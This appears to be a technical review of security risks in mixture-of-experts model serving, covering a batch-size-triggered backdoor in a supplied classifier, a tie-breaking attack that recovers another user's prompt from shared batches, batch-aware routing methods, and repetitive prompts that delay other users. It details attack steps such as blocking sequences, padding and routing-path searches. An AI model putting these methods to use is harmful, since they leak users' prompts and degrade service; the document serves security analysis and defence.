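*Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses expert capacity in image classifiers supplied by the attacker. The supplier trains an early layer to assign any image with a small bright patch in one corner to a chosen class, then trains a deeper layer to cancel that effect. The supplier's code also lowers the deeper layer's capacity factor from about 0.8 in small batches to about 0.3 in large ones, and drops the most confidently routed tokens first. In batches of up to 32 images, which are typical of security checks, the patch worked less than 9% of the time. In batches of 128, the deeper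 layer lost too many tokens to cancel the effect, and the patch worked 76% to 87% of the time.

Batch size matters here only because the supplier's code ties the capacity factor to it. With the batch fixed at 64 images from ImageNet-100, capacity factors of 0.8 and 0.3 gave the same success rates as the small and large batches in the main results. The other images in the batch don't have to come from an attacker. The study adds evidence that dropping tokens at a single layer can reliably flip a model's output when someone has trained the model to depend on those tokens. Zou and colleagues leave language models to future work, partly because the software that runs them doesn't always expose a capacity setting.

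*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that searches for faults in serving software. It assumes a much more realistic attacker, a client who can send valid requests, time them and cancel them, but can't pick a victim, control the scheduler or force a particular wrong output. This client can still trigger faults in how the server reuses stored data, which can corrupt the outputs of other requests running at the same time without any error message. These faults are bugs in the serving software, whereas the buffer overflow attack exploits a capacity limit that is working as designed.

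## The tie-breaking attack that recovers another user's prompt

The buffer overflow attack can change another user's answer, but it doesn't reveal that user's prompt. In their follow-up, Yona and colleagues recovered the prompt with an attack called MoE Tiebreak Leakage. It works on expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the K highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. Without seeing the victim's response, the attacker guesses the next token of the victim's prompt, puts the guess in their own request, and uses the logits returned for that request to tell whether the guess was right.

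### How a tie reveals a token

Suppose the victim's message is "water", with each letter a separate token, and the attacker already knows that it starts with "wa". To test whether the next letter is "t", the attacker sends "wat". Attention uses only the current token and earlier ones, so the model computes the vectors for the victim's "t" and the attacker's "t" from the same three letters. The two vectors are therefore identical when they reach the first router, which gives them the same scores. If the attacker had sent "was" instead, the "s" would almost certainly have received different scores.

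The attacker can't see the victim's scores. But they can fill an expert until it has one place left, with the victim's token and the guess next in line for it. They then run the batch twice, once with their own request ahead of the victim's and once with it behind. The guess fares as follows:

| Score of the guess | Attacker's request first | Victim's request first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the victim's token | Gets the place | Gets the place |
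| Lower than the victim's token | Loses the place | Loses the place |
| Equal to the victim's token | Gets the place | Loses the place |

When the scores differ, the higher one wins and the order is irrelevant. When they are equal, the software has to break the tie, and it favors the token that comes first in the batch. The guess is therefore correct if it gets the place in the first run and loses it in the second. (The paper's own table of these six cases labels the outcomes as the target token's, but they make sense only for the guess.)

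### Filling the expert to the right point

The test works only if the expert's cut-off falls exactly at the victim's token. To arrange this, Yona and colleagues used batches of 32 requests. One was the victim's message and the attacker wrote the other 31, which were of three kinds:

- The probe contains the known beginning of the message followed by the guess. This is the request whose logits the attacker reads.
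- The blocking sequences, 29 of them, contain tokens that the chosen expert scores very highly. These tokens take places ahead of the victim's token.
- The padding sequence is a long, arbitrary text that raises the expert's capacity.

The padding sequence works by raising each expert's capacity, K = BLγ/N, where L is the length of the longest request in the batch. The software extends every shorter request to that length with blank tokens and gives the blanks a routing weight of zero, so they add places at the experts without competing for them. With 32 requests, eight experts, a capacity factor of 1 and a padding sequence of 40 tokens, each expert has 32 × 40 / 8 = 160 places. Without the extra places, the victim's tokens might be dropped before the attacker could test them.

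The attacker then needs exactly 159 tokens to outrank the victim's token at the chosen expert. They prepare the blocking sequences in advance on their own copy of the model. They generate random chunks of text and keep those with at least one token that the router assigns to that expert with a weight of 0.85 or more. Each of the 29 sequences has to supply five or six such tokens to fill the 159 places.

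The exact number of blocking tokens depends on text that the attacker hasn't recovered yet. In "water", the "e" and the "r" may also outrank the "t" at the chosen expert, and each one that does takes a place. The attacker therefore has to guess both the token and its position in the expert's ranking. If the message has M tokens, they may have to try M positions for each guess.

### Why PyTorch's handling of ties matters

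The mathematics of expert choice doesn't specify what happens when two tokens tie for the last place. That depends on the software, in this case the machine-learning library PyTorch. Its topk function returns the largest values in a list, and in the version that Yona and colleagues used (2.2.0, on a GPU), it does this by sorting the list. For lists of 32 values or fewer, it uses a method that can change the order of equal values, while for longer lists it uses methods that preserve their order.

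The researchers showed the difference by passing lists of identical values to the function. With 32 values on a GPU, the positions came back scrambled, starting with the last few. With 33, they came back in order. On a CPU, the order was scrambled in both cases, so the attack would need another way to exploit ties there. The padding sequence therefore also serves to keep the number of values above 32. In the experiments, expert capacity ranged from 80 to 240.

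This particular attack is fragile because a later version of the library could break ties differently, even if the model didn't change. The competition for places that the attack depends on would remain.

### Checking a known prompt and extracting an unknown one

The attack has two forms. The simpler one, which Yona and colleagues call the oracle attack, checks whether the victim's message exactly matches a candidate the attacker already has. The attacker puts the whole candidate in the probe and tests only its last token. The vector for that token depends on all the tokens before it, so a tie there confirms the entire message. If the candidate is correct, the attacker knows every token in the batch and can use a local copy of the model to work out where the last token will rank, so two queries to the target model are enough.

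This version of the attack would suit a message with only a few unknown details. If the attacker knew the text of a form letter and had a list of 500 people who might be named in it, they could check the whole list with 1,000 queries.

The second form, the leakage attack, needs no candidate. It starts from an empty prefix and repeats these steps:

1. Guess the next token and its position in the expert's ranking.
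2. Build the batch, with enough blocking tokens to leave one place at that position.
3. Run the batch twice, swapping the order of the probe and the victim's message.
4. Work out from the probe's logits which experts processed the guessed token in each run.
5. If the chosen expert processed it only when the probe came first, add the token to the known prefix and move on to the next one. Otherwise, try another position or another guess.

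Each correct guess becomes part of the next probe, so a mistake would spoil all the guesses that follow it.

### Working out the route from the logits

Step 4 takes most of the computation. When the order is swapped, the probe's logits can change for reasons unrelated to the guess, so a change alone does not confirm it. Tiny rounding differences can change the logits, and so can the unknown end of the victim's message, by pushing tokens of the known prefix out of other experts.

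The third reason is that the probe repeats the whole known prefix, so its "w" and "a" tie with the same letters in the victim's message. If one of those pairs falls at the cut-off of some other expert, swapping the order changes which copy that expert processes. The next layer's attention then carries the difference to the guessed token, and the logits change even though the guess is wrong.

To rule out these false alarms, the attacker has to find out exactly which experts processed the guessed token. Yona and colleagues record this in a table they call the token's routing path, with one row per expert and one column per layer. An entry is 1 if the expert processed the token in that layer and 0 if it didn't. With N experts and D layers, the table has DN entries, so there are 2^(DN) possible paths.

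The attacker runs the guessed token through a local copy of the model once for each possible path, switching experts on and off to follow that path, and stores the resulting logits. They then find the stored logits closest to those the target model returned. This match identifies the path the token took in the target model, which shows whether the chosen expert processed it.

The attack wouldn't need this search on a model with a single mixture-of-experts layer. No later attention layer would mix the effects of different lost places, so a lost place would show up directly in the token's own logits.

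### Results on 1,000 English words

Yona and colleagues used the 1,000 most common English words, split into single characters, as the victim's messages. The attack recovered 996 of the words in full, and 4,833 of the 4,838 characters. It sent an average of up to about 100 queries per character to the target model, and many more to the local copy.

Of the five missing characters, one was in a four-letter word and four were in nine-letter words. Since the attack failed on four words in total, three of the ten nine-letter words must have been incomplete. It recovered all seven words of ten or eleven letters, but that is too few to show how it would do on a long text. The researchers found that the attack becomes harder as messages get longer.

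These success rates combine many attempts. The attacker could try each of the eight experts in the first layer and six lengths of padding sequence, moving on as soon as any attempt worked. The later experts raised the success rate only slightly, but all eight were needed to get it above 99%.

A padding length of 40 tokens worked best, and the attack recovered every five-letter word with that length alone. A shorter padding sequence leaves fewer places, so the victim's tokens are more likely to be dropped before the test. A longer one creates more places for the attacker to fill, so each blocking sequence needs more blocking tokens. These are hard to find, so the sequences fill up with other tokens that can disturb the routing of the victim's message.

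The experiment is good evidence that selection across a batch can leak a prompt, because the attack had a 99.6% success rate and picking letters at random would almost never get a whole word right. That rate doesn't measure how well the attack would work on a deployed system, because the researchers simplified nearly every part of the problem.

### What the researchers simplified

The attack targeted only the first two of Mixtral's 32 layers, with the usual router replaced by expert choice. Replacing the router is probably less serious than removing the other layers. Zhang and colleagues, working on diffusion language models, made the same switch in the already trained LLaDA-MoE without changing its weights. Its score on the programming test HumanEval fell only from 0.42 to 0.38, and fine-tuning more than made up the loss. A two-layer slice of Mixtral, however, can hardly produce sensible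 text. Two layers are still enough to show that the routing leaks, and using so few kept the search over routing paths small enough to run.

The attacker also had only 27 tokens to choose from, the lowercase letters and the space. These were enough only because the researchers had split the words into characters. Mixtral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, many of them whole words or parts of words, so an attacker facing normal text would have far more candidates at each step. The published algorithm also assumes that the attacker knows the length of the victim's message.

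Two identical tokens should get identical scores, but tiny floating-point differences can separate them, and then the order in the batch no longer decides which one gets the place. Yona and colleagues therefore rounded the numbers to five digits. They describe these numbers as router weights in the main text but as attention outputs in the appendix's list of parameters. Their published code rounds the routing weights after the softmax, which they call a simplifying assumption in a comment. The code matches the main text and is probably the better guide to what they did. They give no success rate without rounding, so it isn't clear how often exact ties would occur on an unmodified model.

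They also assumed a very powerful attacker, who has:

- a complete copy of the model
- control over where each request goes in the batch
- the ability to run the victim's message again and again, always alongside the attacker's requests

The last of these may be the hardest to get in practice. At 100 queries per character, recovering a five-letter word takes about 500 runs of the same message, but a normal server processes a prompt only once, during prefill. An attacker who shared that pass could make only one of the two runs needed to test a single guess. A fixed system prompt that an application sends with every request would give the attacker more chances, unless the server processed it once and reused the stored result.

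The attacker also needs the service to return logits. Losing one place in an expert's buffer would often leave the most likely next token unchanged, so an attacker who saw only text would miss much of the signal.

Unlike the attacker in the buffer overflow experiment, however, this one doesn't need the logits for the victim's request.

### Where the right kind of routing might occur

The attack also requires a model that uses expert choice across several users' requests. According to Zhang and colleagues, large mixture-of-experts models that write one token at a time all use token choice. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to practical constraints during generation. With token choice, the router can place a token without waiting for later tokens or working out an allocation for the whole batch.

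Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that expert choice might not suit this kind of generation, because their version used future tokens. One solution they suggested was to collect many requests, put each token from a request into a different group, and let the experts choose within each group. A token would then no longer compete with later tokens from its own request. But users would compete more directly, because every other token in the group would come from a different request, which on a public service would often mean a different user. The paper left the idea for future work, two years before anyone described the tie-breaking attack.

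A model trained with expert choice can use a different routing method when it serves users. In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 575-million-parameter model with experts choosing from 512,000 tokens at a time. They then ran it, without retraining, with a fixed score threshold for each expert, so that a token went to an expert whenever its score was high enough, whatever the other tokens scored. Tokens therefore didn't compete for an expert's last place, and there were no ties to break. The model's prediction error was almost the same as that of a model trained mostly with thresholds (2.843 compared with 2.844).

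### The cost of a longer prompt and a deeper model

For each of the M tokens in the message, the attacker may have to try all V tokens in the vocabulary at up to M positions. The number of guesses therefore grows as

O(VM²)

and each guess takes two queries. For a five-letter word and 27 possible characters, VM² is 675. For a prompt of 100 tokens and Mixtral's full vocabulary, it is 320 million. These are upper limits, since the attacker stops at the first correct guess for each token, but even a small fraction of 320 million would be a great many queries to send with the same victim.

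The local search grows much faster. Each guess may require the attacker to check every routing path, so the total is

O(2^(DN) VM²)

With two layers of eight experts, there are 2^16 = 65,536 paths. With all 32 of Mixtral's layers, there are 2^256, a 78-digit number and too many for any computer to try.

Even with two layers, Yona and colleagues took shortcuts. They estimated the path and checked only paths that differed from the estimate in at most four entries, which left 2,517 of the 65,536. If the two runs gave nearly the same logits, they assumed the guess was wrong and skipped the search. They don't claim these shortcuts solve the problem for deeper models. With 32 layers, a limit of four entries would still leave about 178 million paths, and the estimate would probably be less accurate, because an error in one layer affects the routing in the next.

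The oracle attack avoids this search because the attacker can predict the path from the candidate, so depth affects this form of the attack least. It still requires exact ties, the right position in the batch, and the victim's message in both runs.

### Proposed improvements

Yona and colleagues say the attack currently needs too many resources to be feasible against real systems, and they describe their attacker's abilities as unrealistic. But they expect better versions and suggest several ways to develop them.

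Some changes to the attack would reduce the number of queries. A language model could propose likely next tokens, so the attacker wouldn't have to try the whole vocabulary in order. A binary search could find the token's position in the expert's ranking in about seven steps instead of 100 for a 100-token prompt. The attacker could also learn from wrong guesses, because each one shows whether the victim's token scores higher or lower than the guess. The attacker can compute every possible token's score on their own copy of the model, so in principle each test could rule out half of the remaining candidates, and about 15 tests would cover a vocabulary of 32,000. If all this worked together, the 320 million guesses for a 100-token prompt would fall to something like 10,000.

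Learning from unequal scores would also make the attack less dependent on exact ties, and therefore on rounding and PyTorch's sorting methods. This seems the most important suggestion because it would turn a trick that relies on one library's behavior into a more general attack on selection across a batch.

Other suggestions for searching over routing paths are to train a model to infer the path from the logits, or to target the last mixture-of-experts layer, after which no attention spreads the effects. But the victim's token and the guess would tie there only if every earlier layer had treated them and their prefixes alike. In a deep model, one copy would have many chances to lose a place that the other kept.

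The researchers also think that better blocking sequences could reduce interference with the victim's tokens, and that putting several probes in one batch might let the attacker check a candidate with a single query. They think the attack could work without a copy of the model, though inefficiently. None of these changes would give the attacker control over the batch, so the researchers suggest studying whether an attacker could influence batching by timing requests or exploiting features of the serving software.

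Nobody seems to have published a working version of any of these improvements. Küchler and colleagues could tamper with the model itself, but even they couldn't copy the victim's prompt directly, because their trigger takes effect after the model has read it. Instead, they altered the model's internal vectors to make it repeat the prompt before answering, which worked often but not always.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes the closest thing to a learned link between routing and text, but its decoder works in the opposite direction, predicting text from routing. It recovers 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the experts that processed them. The decoder is given a complete record of the routing, whereas the tie-breaking attacker has to infer the routing from logits, one token at a time.

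## Whether current serving systems still let requests compete

The buffer overflow and tie-breaking attacks both depend on an expert running out of room for tokens. Neither can work under dropless serving, in which every token reaches the experts the router chose for it, however many other tokens go there too. The public evidence suggests that dropless serving is now the usual practice. But it can be slow, and researchers have recently proposed several ways to speed it up that let the batch influence routing again.

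### Evidence for dropless serving

Mixtral's default code has no capacity limit. *Capacity-Aware Inference*, which argues for bringing limits back, reports that existing models "often adopt a dropless strategy" at inference. It also reports that DeepSeek dropped tokens while training its V2 model, but that its V3 model handles popular experts at inference by keeping extra copies of them on other devices. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes ordinary batched serving as sending each token to its own top-scoring experts, independently of the other tokens.

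There is indirect but fairly good evidence that the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang don't normally make requests compete for experts. Several research teams have built faster routing methods on these servers and compared them with the model's original routing. With the original routing, the server runs every expert that any token chose. This shows how the software normally handles models such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, though it doesn't rule out a capacity limit that an operator could switch on.

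This evidence all comes from systems built around GPUs. Servers built on TPUs, where capacity limits began, might still have a reason to use them, but it's unclear whether any current ones do. It's also unclear whether closed commercial services use capacity limits, because outsiders can't inspect their routing.

### The busiest expert and capacity-aware inference

When a model's experts are spread over several GPUs, each layer takes as long as its busiest expert. *Capacity-Aware Inference* calls this the straggler effect and reports that some experts in the open model OLMoE received more than seven times the average load, even though training had penalized uneven loads.

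The proposed remedy is to limit each expert to γN̄ tokens, where N̄ is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is the capacity factor. If the router sends Nᵢ tokens to expert i, the share of assignments that the system drops is

dropped share = Σ max(0, Nᵢ − γN̄) / Σ Nᵢ

with both sums running over all the experts. Suppose a batch produces 192 assignments to eight experts, an average of 24, and the loads are 60, 36, 24, 20, 16, 14, 12 and 10. With γ = 1.5, each expert has 36 places. Only the first expert overflows, by 24 tokens, so the system drops 24 of the 192 assignments, or 12.5%. The busiest load falls from 60 to 36, and if time is proportional to load, the layer runs 67% faster. A few lost assignments can save a lot of time because they all come from the expert that everyone else is waiting for.

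The measured result for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was similar. Dropping 12% of all assignments made inference 85% faster. (This follows the paper's formula, although its text refers to 12% of "overloaded tokens".) With γ = 1.5, the average score on nine benchmarks fell from 74.3 to 73.8. Expanded Drop, a variant that lets each token also try the other experts on its own GPU, scored 74.5 with almost the same speedup.

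Mixtral suited this method because each GPU held only one or two experts. When a GPU holds eight or more, their loads partly average out, so limiting the busiest expert saves less time. For such cases, the paper also tests a limit on each GPU's total load, which made a Qwen3 model 1.31 times as fast and lowered its average score from 75.6 to 74.8.

The method drops the tokens with the lowest router scores, so the order of the requests doesn't matter, and the paper calls the method stable for that reason. It still isn't batch-invariant, because higher-scoring tokens from other requests can take a token's place. Only tokens that start on the same GPU compete.

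The speed tests used batches of about 8,000 sequences of 512 tokens each, or roughly four million tokens per pass, in Megatron-LM, software best known for training. The results are weak evidence about decode steps, where each request contributes a single token and the bottleneck is different.

### Why decoding favors fewer experts

In a decode step, an expert may have only one or two vectors to process, so the GPU spends most of its time fetching the expert's weights from memory. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, write the time for one layer as

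time = bT + aBk

where T is the number of different experts that the batch needs, b is the time to fetch one of them, B is the number of tokens, k is the number of experts per token, and a is the time an expert takes to process one token. By their estimate, a Qwen3 model would need a batch of about 1,600 tokens before computation became the bottleneck. With smaller batches, the time depends mainly on T.

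T grows quickly with the batch. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them, so the chance that a token doesn't need a particular expert is 1 − 8/128, or 0.9375. If 16 tokens choose uniformly and independently, the chance that none of them needs it is 0.9375¹⁶, or about 0.36. The expected number of experts to load is therefore

128(1 − (1 − 8/128)¹⁶) ≈ 82

compared with eight for a single token.

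Real tokens share experts more often than this. Oncescu and colleagues measured an average of 48.8 experts when they ran the same model on benchmarks with up to 16 requests at a time. *SERE* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.8 for a batch of 16 and 93.4 for a batch of 128. Even so, 16 requests need about six times as many experts as one.

*ELDR* (2026) reports that this model's mixture-of-experts layers took 4.7 times as long with 128 active experts as with 16, while changing the batch size made little difference if the number of active experts stayed the same. It proposes putting similar requests on the same machine, since batches from one subject area needed 17% to 21% fewer experts than mixed ones. This changes which requests are batched together but not how the router chooses experts.

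The other approach is batch-aware routing, which changes a token's experts according to the other tokens in the batch. Those tokens influence which experts the server loads, so a token may be sent to experts that the router wouldn't otherwise have selected for it, even though no expert has reached a capacity limit.

### Opportunistic Expert Activation step by step

Oncescu and colleagues give each token a few experts of its own and let it borrow the rest from its neighbours. At every mixture-of-experts layer, their simplified algorithm works as follows:

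1. Rank the experts for each token by router score and keep the top k₀. This baseline set doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.
2. Combine the baseline sets of all the tokens. The server loads these experts and no others.
3. Go down each token's ranking from position k₀ + 1 and add any expert that is already in the combined set, until the token has k experts or the list ends.
4. Rescale the router's scores for the chosen experts so that they add up to one.

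Step 3 costs almost nothing because the weights are already on the chip. The researchers call it piggybacking.

For example, suppose the token from the first section, with router scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 at four experts, is in a batch with one other request. Let k be 2 and k₀ be 1.

| First choice of the other request's token | Experts the first token uses | Their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 only | 1.00 |
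| Expert 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Expert 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.82 and 0.18 |
| Expert 4 | 1 and 4 | 0.95 and 0.05 |

Only the second row matches ordinary routing. In the last row, the token uses its lowest-ranked expert because another user's token required that expert. Oncescu and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding experts ranked too low, but at the best settings this made the results worse.

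They say that the method gives every token a quality baseline that doesn't depend on the batch, but this is true only within a layer. As the table shows, the weight of the token's own top expert changes with its neighbours. This changes the vector passed to the next layer, where the router may then rank the experts differently. So after the first mixture-of-experts layer, even the baseline set can depend on other people's requests.

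With k₀ = 3, the method halved the number of active experts in the 30-billion-parameter model and cut the time spent in its mixture-of-experts layers by 39%. In Qwen3-235B, with k₀ = 5, it cut that time by 15%. The abstract reports no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but the larger model's score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 68.5 to 66.1, which the main text treats as a real but slight decline.

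A control experiment in the paper suggests how much the neighbours matter. It left out step 3, so each token had only its own top k₀ experts, as would happen if a request were alone in the batch or if its neighbours needed only experts that it already had. At the more aggressive setting, k₀ = 3, Qwen3-235B scored 5.7 on LiveCodeBench without the borrowed experts and 63.4 with them, so nearly all of its score depended on experts that other requests happened to need. At k₀ = 5, it scored 53.5 without them and 66.1 with them.

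An operator could avoid the worst of this by raising k₀ when few requests are running. Oncescu and colleagues suggest doing so but leave the details as an open problem.

### XShare, SERE and BASE

Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues (2026), in *XShare*, make more of the choice of experts at the level of the batch. They add up each expert's router scores over all the tokens, load the experts with the highest totals up to a fixed budget, and route each token to its top k among those. In most settings, they first reserve each token's highest-scoring expert or its top two. In one test without this reservation, the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, fell by more than 20 points.

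SERE, a method by Wu and colleagues, keeps each token's top one or two experts and can redirect its other choices. Before serving, the operator runs sample text through the model and records how similar the experts' outputs are. During decoding, if an expert isn't a top choice for any token in the batch, the server sends the tokens assigned to it to the most similar expert that is a top choice. An expert with no close substitute stays active.

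*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) sets a fixed number of experts for the whole batch and makes no guarantees to individual tokens. It scores each expert by how much the layer's output would change without it, measured as the squared size of the expert's weighted contribution, summed over the tokens routed to it. Computing this exactly would require running the expert first, so a small linear model predicts the size of the expert's output from each token's vector. The server loads the experts with the highest totals, and each token uses the ones its router ranks highest among those loaded. If an expert matters a lot for one token but little for the others, the server may leave that expert out.

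The results below are for moderate settings. Accuracy is averaged over each paper's own benchmarks and listed first for ordinary routing, then for the new method.

| Method and model | What a token always keeps | What depends on the batch | Reported speed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic Expert Activation, Qwen3-30B | Its top three experts | Which others it can borrow | 39% less time in mixture-of-experts layers | 73.9, then 73.3 |
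| XShare, GPT-OSS-120B | Its top expert | Which others it can choose from | 7% to 13% more tokens per second | 81.5, then 80.7 |
| SERE, Qwen3-30B | Its top two experts | Which experts replace the rest | 26% less time per token | 82.2, then 80.4 |
| BASE, Qwen3-30B | Nothing | Which experts it can choose from | 60% more tokens per second | 82.5, then 82.5 |

The speeds aren't directly comparable, since the first row covers only part of the model and the teams used different hardware and workloads. Some of the headline claims also need care. Wu and colleagues advertise a speedup of up to 2.0 times with minimal loss of quality, but that speed came from keeping only one expert per token in the small model Qwen1.5-MoE, whose average score at that setting fell from 48.5 to between 38 and 40. Vankov and colleagues report cutting the active experts in DeepSeek-R1 by 73%, from 160.4 to 43.4, with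 a batch of 16. Sixteen tokens with eight experts each can need at most 128, so the starting figure can't describe an ordinary decode step. The abstract of the conference version of *XShare* gives throughput gains of 10% to 37%, where the earlier version gave up to 14% with speculative decoding. (In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which puts more tokens in each pass.)

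Abbasi and colleagues compared most of these methods at matched speeds. On Qwen3-30B, with settings that made the model about 60% to 70% faster, their method scored an average of 76.4, Opportunistic Expert Activation 43.0 and SERE 37.5. The other two methods were keeping only one expert per token. Oncescu and colleagues never went below three in their own tests of Opportunistic Expert Activation. Wu and colleagues did test SERE with one, but Abbasi and colleagues switched off its protection for experts with no close substitute. The results therefore reflect extreme settings more than the way an operator would run these methods.

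The papers also differ on whether one expert can replace another. Wu and colleagues found groups of experts with similar outputs and based their method on this finding. Abbasi and colleagues looked only at experts that the router had chosen for the same token and found their outputs almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, on a scale from −1 to 1. When they replaced missing experts with the most similar loaded ones, the average score was 27.5, compared with 74.2 when they left the missing experts out. If they're right, redirecting a token can harm the output more than dropping it.

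The two teams' results for SERE itself differ even more. With one guaranteed expert per token in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Wu and colleagues report an average score of 55.3 and Abbasi and colleagues report 26.3, although the unmodified model scored about the same in both papers. Batch size may partly explain the difference. Abbasi and colleagues varied it from 8 to 128 and found that both SERE and Opportunistic Expert Activation lost accuracy as the batch got smaller. In a smaller batch, a token has fewer loaded experts to fall back on.

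### What average accuracy can't show

That last result means that under these two methods, the quality of a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. But the result is an average over many questions, which can hide most of this dependence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, with different neighbours each time, and gets 80 right in both runs. The same 20 answers may have been wrong each time, or 20 correct answers may have become wrong while 20 wrong ones became correct. In the second case, the neighbours changed whether 40 of the answers were right, even though the score stayed the same.

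A direct test would run the same request in many different batches and count how often its output changed. It would need the same count under ordinary routing as a baseline, because rounding already causes some variation. None of the papers on these methods reports such a test.

The mixed-batch experiment in *XShare* comes closest to measuring the effect of other users' requests. Vankov and colleagues ran batches of four requests, each from a different benchmark, and compared the results with ordinary routing. With one reserved expert per token and four per request, throughput rose by 13% on AIME and 17% on the science benchmark GPQA. The AIME score rose by 2.5 points and the GPQA score fell by 1.5. When all four requests came from the same benchmark, the same setting had raised the scores by 4.2 and 0.5 points. Mixing the benchmarks might explain the differences, but AIME has only 30 questions,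 so one question is worth more than three points in a single run. The experiment is reasonable evidence that mixing subjects doesn't ruin average accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much an individual user's answer depended on the other three requests.

There is also no public evidence that a commercial service uses any of these methods. Several of the researchers work for companies that serve models or run large online businesses, including Together AI, Amazon Web Services and Alibaba's shopping platforms, but the papers describe only experiments. The methods need no retraining, and Wu and colleagues say theirs takes one extra line of code in vLLM, so a service could easily adopt one, and users might not notice.

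No attack on batch-aware routing seems to have been published either. An attacker might exploit Opportunistic Expert Activation by sending tokens that need as few different experts as possible, which would leave few loaded experts for the victim's tokens to borrow. Under XShare or BASE, an attacker with 15 of the 16 requests in a batch would supply most of the scores that decide which experts the server loads. Repeated tokens might work for both attacks, since Huang and colleagues found that they go to the same few experts. The attacker would still have to share a batch with the victim. These methods mainly target decoding, when the model processes tokens it has just generated, so the attacker would also have to get the model to produce the right text, perhaps by asking it to repeat a word. Nobody has shown that these attacks would work. But the oldest of the four methods dates only from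 late 2025, so the lack of published attacks is weak evidence that they are safe.

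## Attacks that delay other users or read their routing

Dropless serving ends the competition for places at an expert, but requests in a batch still share processors and must finish each layer together. One user's tokens can therefore slow down another user's answer even if they don't change it. The router's choices also depend on the text, so anyone who can see which experts are active may be able to infer the text.

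### Overloading one device

When operators spread a model's experts over several GPUs, each layer has to wait for the busiest GPU. Ordinary text keeps the load fairly even, but nothing enforces that balance when the trained model processes unusual text.

Huang and colleagues exploit this with prompts that repeat a single token. The repeated tokens go to the same few experts because attention and position information change their vectors only slightly, so the router receives nearly the same input each time. Repeating nearly any token in the vocabulary has this effect. In Mixtral and Qwen3-30B, the effect was about equally strong in prompts of 100 and 16,384 tokens.

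The delay depends on where those experts are. If there are D GPUs with E experts each, and every token uses k experts, the busiest GPU can receive up to

min(k, E) × D / k

times its even share of the work. With Mixtral on eight GPUs, E is 1 and k is 2, so the limit is four. Two GPUs then do all the work in a layer while the other six wait. With Qwen3-30B on eight GPUs, each GPU has 16 experts and k is 8, so the limit is eight. But this happens only if all eight chosen experts are on the same GPU. The attacker can't arrange this, and eight experts will usually be scattered over several GPUs.

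### How long other users wait

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models with the vLLM server on a machine with eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs, and used as many as four such machines linked together for larger tests. They filled each batch with 16,384 tokens of ordinary prompts, then replaced half or all of the requests with repetitive ones. They measured the time to first token, which is how long a user waits for the answer to begin.

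| Model | GPUs | Added wait, half the batch repetitive | Added wait, whole batch repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 7% | 23% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 61% | 148% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8 | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B | 32 | 53% | 115% |

On eight GPUs, a fully repetitive batch raised the time to first token by 20% to 148% across the 13 models. This is the paper's main result, but such a batch contains no other user's requests, so it delays other users only by making them wait longer for their own batch to start. Half-repetitive batches better show the effect on a user who shares a batch with the attacker. They raised the time to first token by 7% to 65% on eight GPUs, and the attacker has to supply half the requests.

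Huang and colleagues also claim that the attack breaks service guarantees, but this is a projection. They fitted a statistical distribution to real prompt lengths and multiplied every waiting time by the measured slowdown. If an operator promises that 99% of requests will get their first token within a certain time, they calculated that between 1.4% and 13.6% would miss the deadline. The 13.6% figure applies the 148% slowdown to every user, but they measured that slowdown in batches with no other users' requests. With the 65% slowdown from a half-repetitive batch, the same formula gives about 5%.

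In a separate test, the researchers sent 20,000-token prompts, some repetitive and some ordinary, to commercial services running eight open models. On average, the first token took 1.9 to 7.1 times as long to arrive for the repetitive prompts as for the ordinary ones. The researchers spaced their requests minutes apart to avoid disrupting the services and timed only their own requests, so the test did not measure harm to other customers.

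It's also unclear how much of the difference came from routing. Mixtral took 4.9 times as long on average, but the formula gives a limit of four on up to eight GPUs, and that limit applies only to the expert layers. Chance could explain the excess, since the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 3.1. Something else in the services may also have slowed the repetitive prompts.

Moving experts between GPUs helps only in some cases. Putting the experts that attract repeated tokens on separate GPUs lowered an imbalance score for Qwen3-30B on eight GPUs to 0.08. An automatic balancer that already had data from the attack lowered it only to 0.14. Neither method helped Llama 4 Scout, which uses one expert per token, because whichever GPU holds that expert still has to process the repeated tokens.

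Filtering out repetitive prompts looks easier, but Huang and colleagues object that a filter based on how predictable a text is would also reject program code. Their own measurements weaken this objection. On a scale where 1 means perfectly predictable, repetitive prompts of 512 tokens or more scored between 1.08 and 1.21, and code of the same lengths scored between 3.8 and 6.3. Their stronger objection is that the filter needs a second language model to check every request. Counting repeated tokens would catch the basic attack without a second model, at least until the attacker varied the text.

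### Delay without an attacker

Users also slow each other down by accident, and the effect can be just as large. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured how quickly a server generated output for a request with 10,000 tokens of context. Alone, the request took 8.01 milliseconds per output token. Sharing the server with one request of 128,000 tokens raised this to 11.08 milliseconds (38.3% more), and sharing it with two raised it to 14.39 milliseconds (79.7% more than alone).

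This delay comes from attention rather than expert routing, so it would also happen in a dense model. At each decode step, attention has to read the stored data for every earlier token in every request, and a long request adds a lot of work. Because all the requests in the batch move to the next token together, the short one has to wait for the long one.

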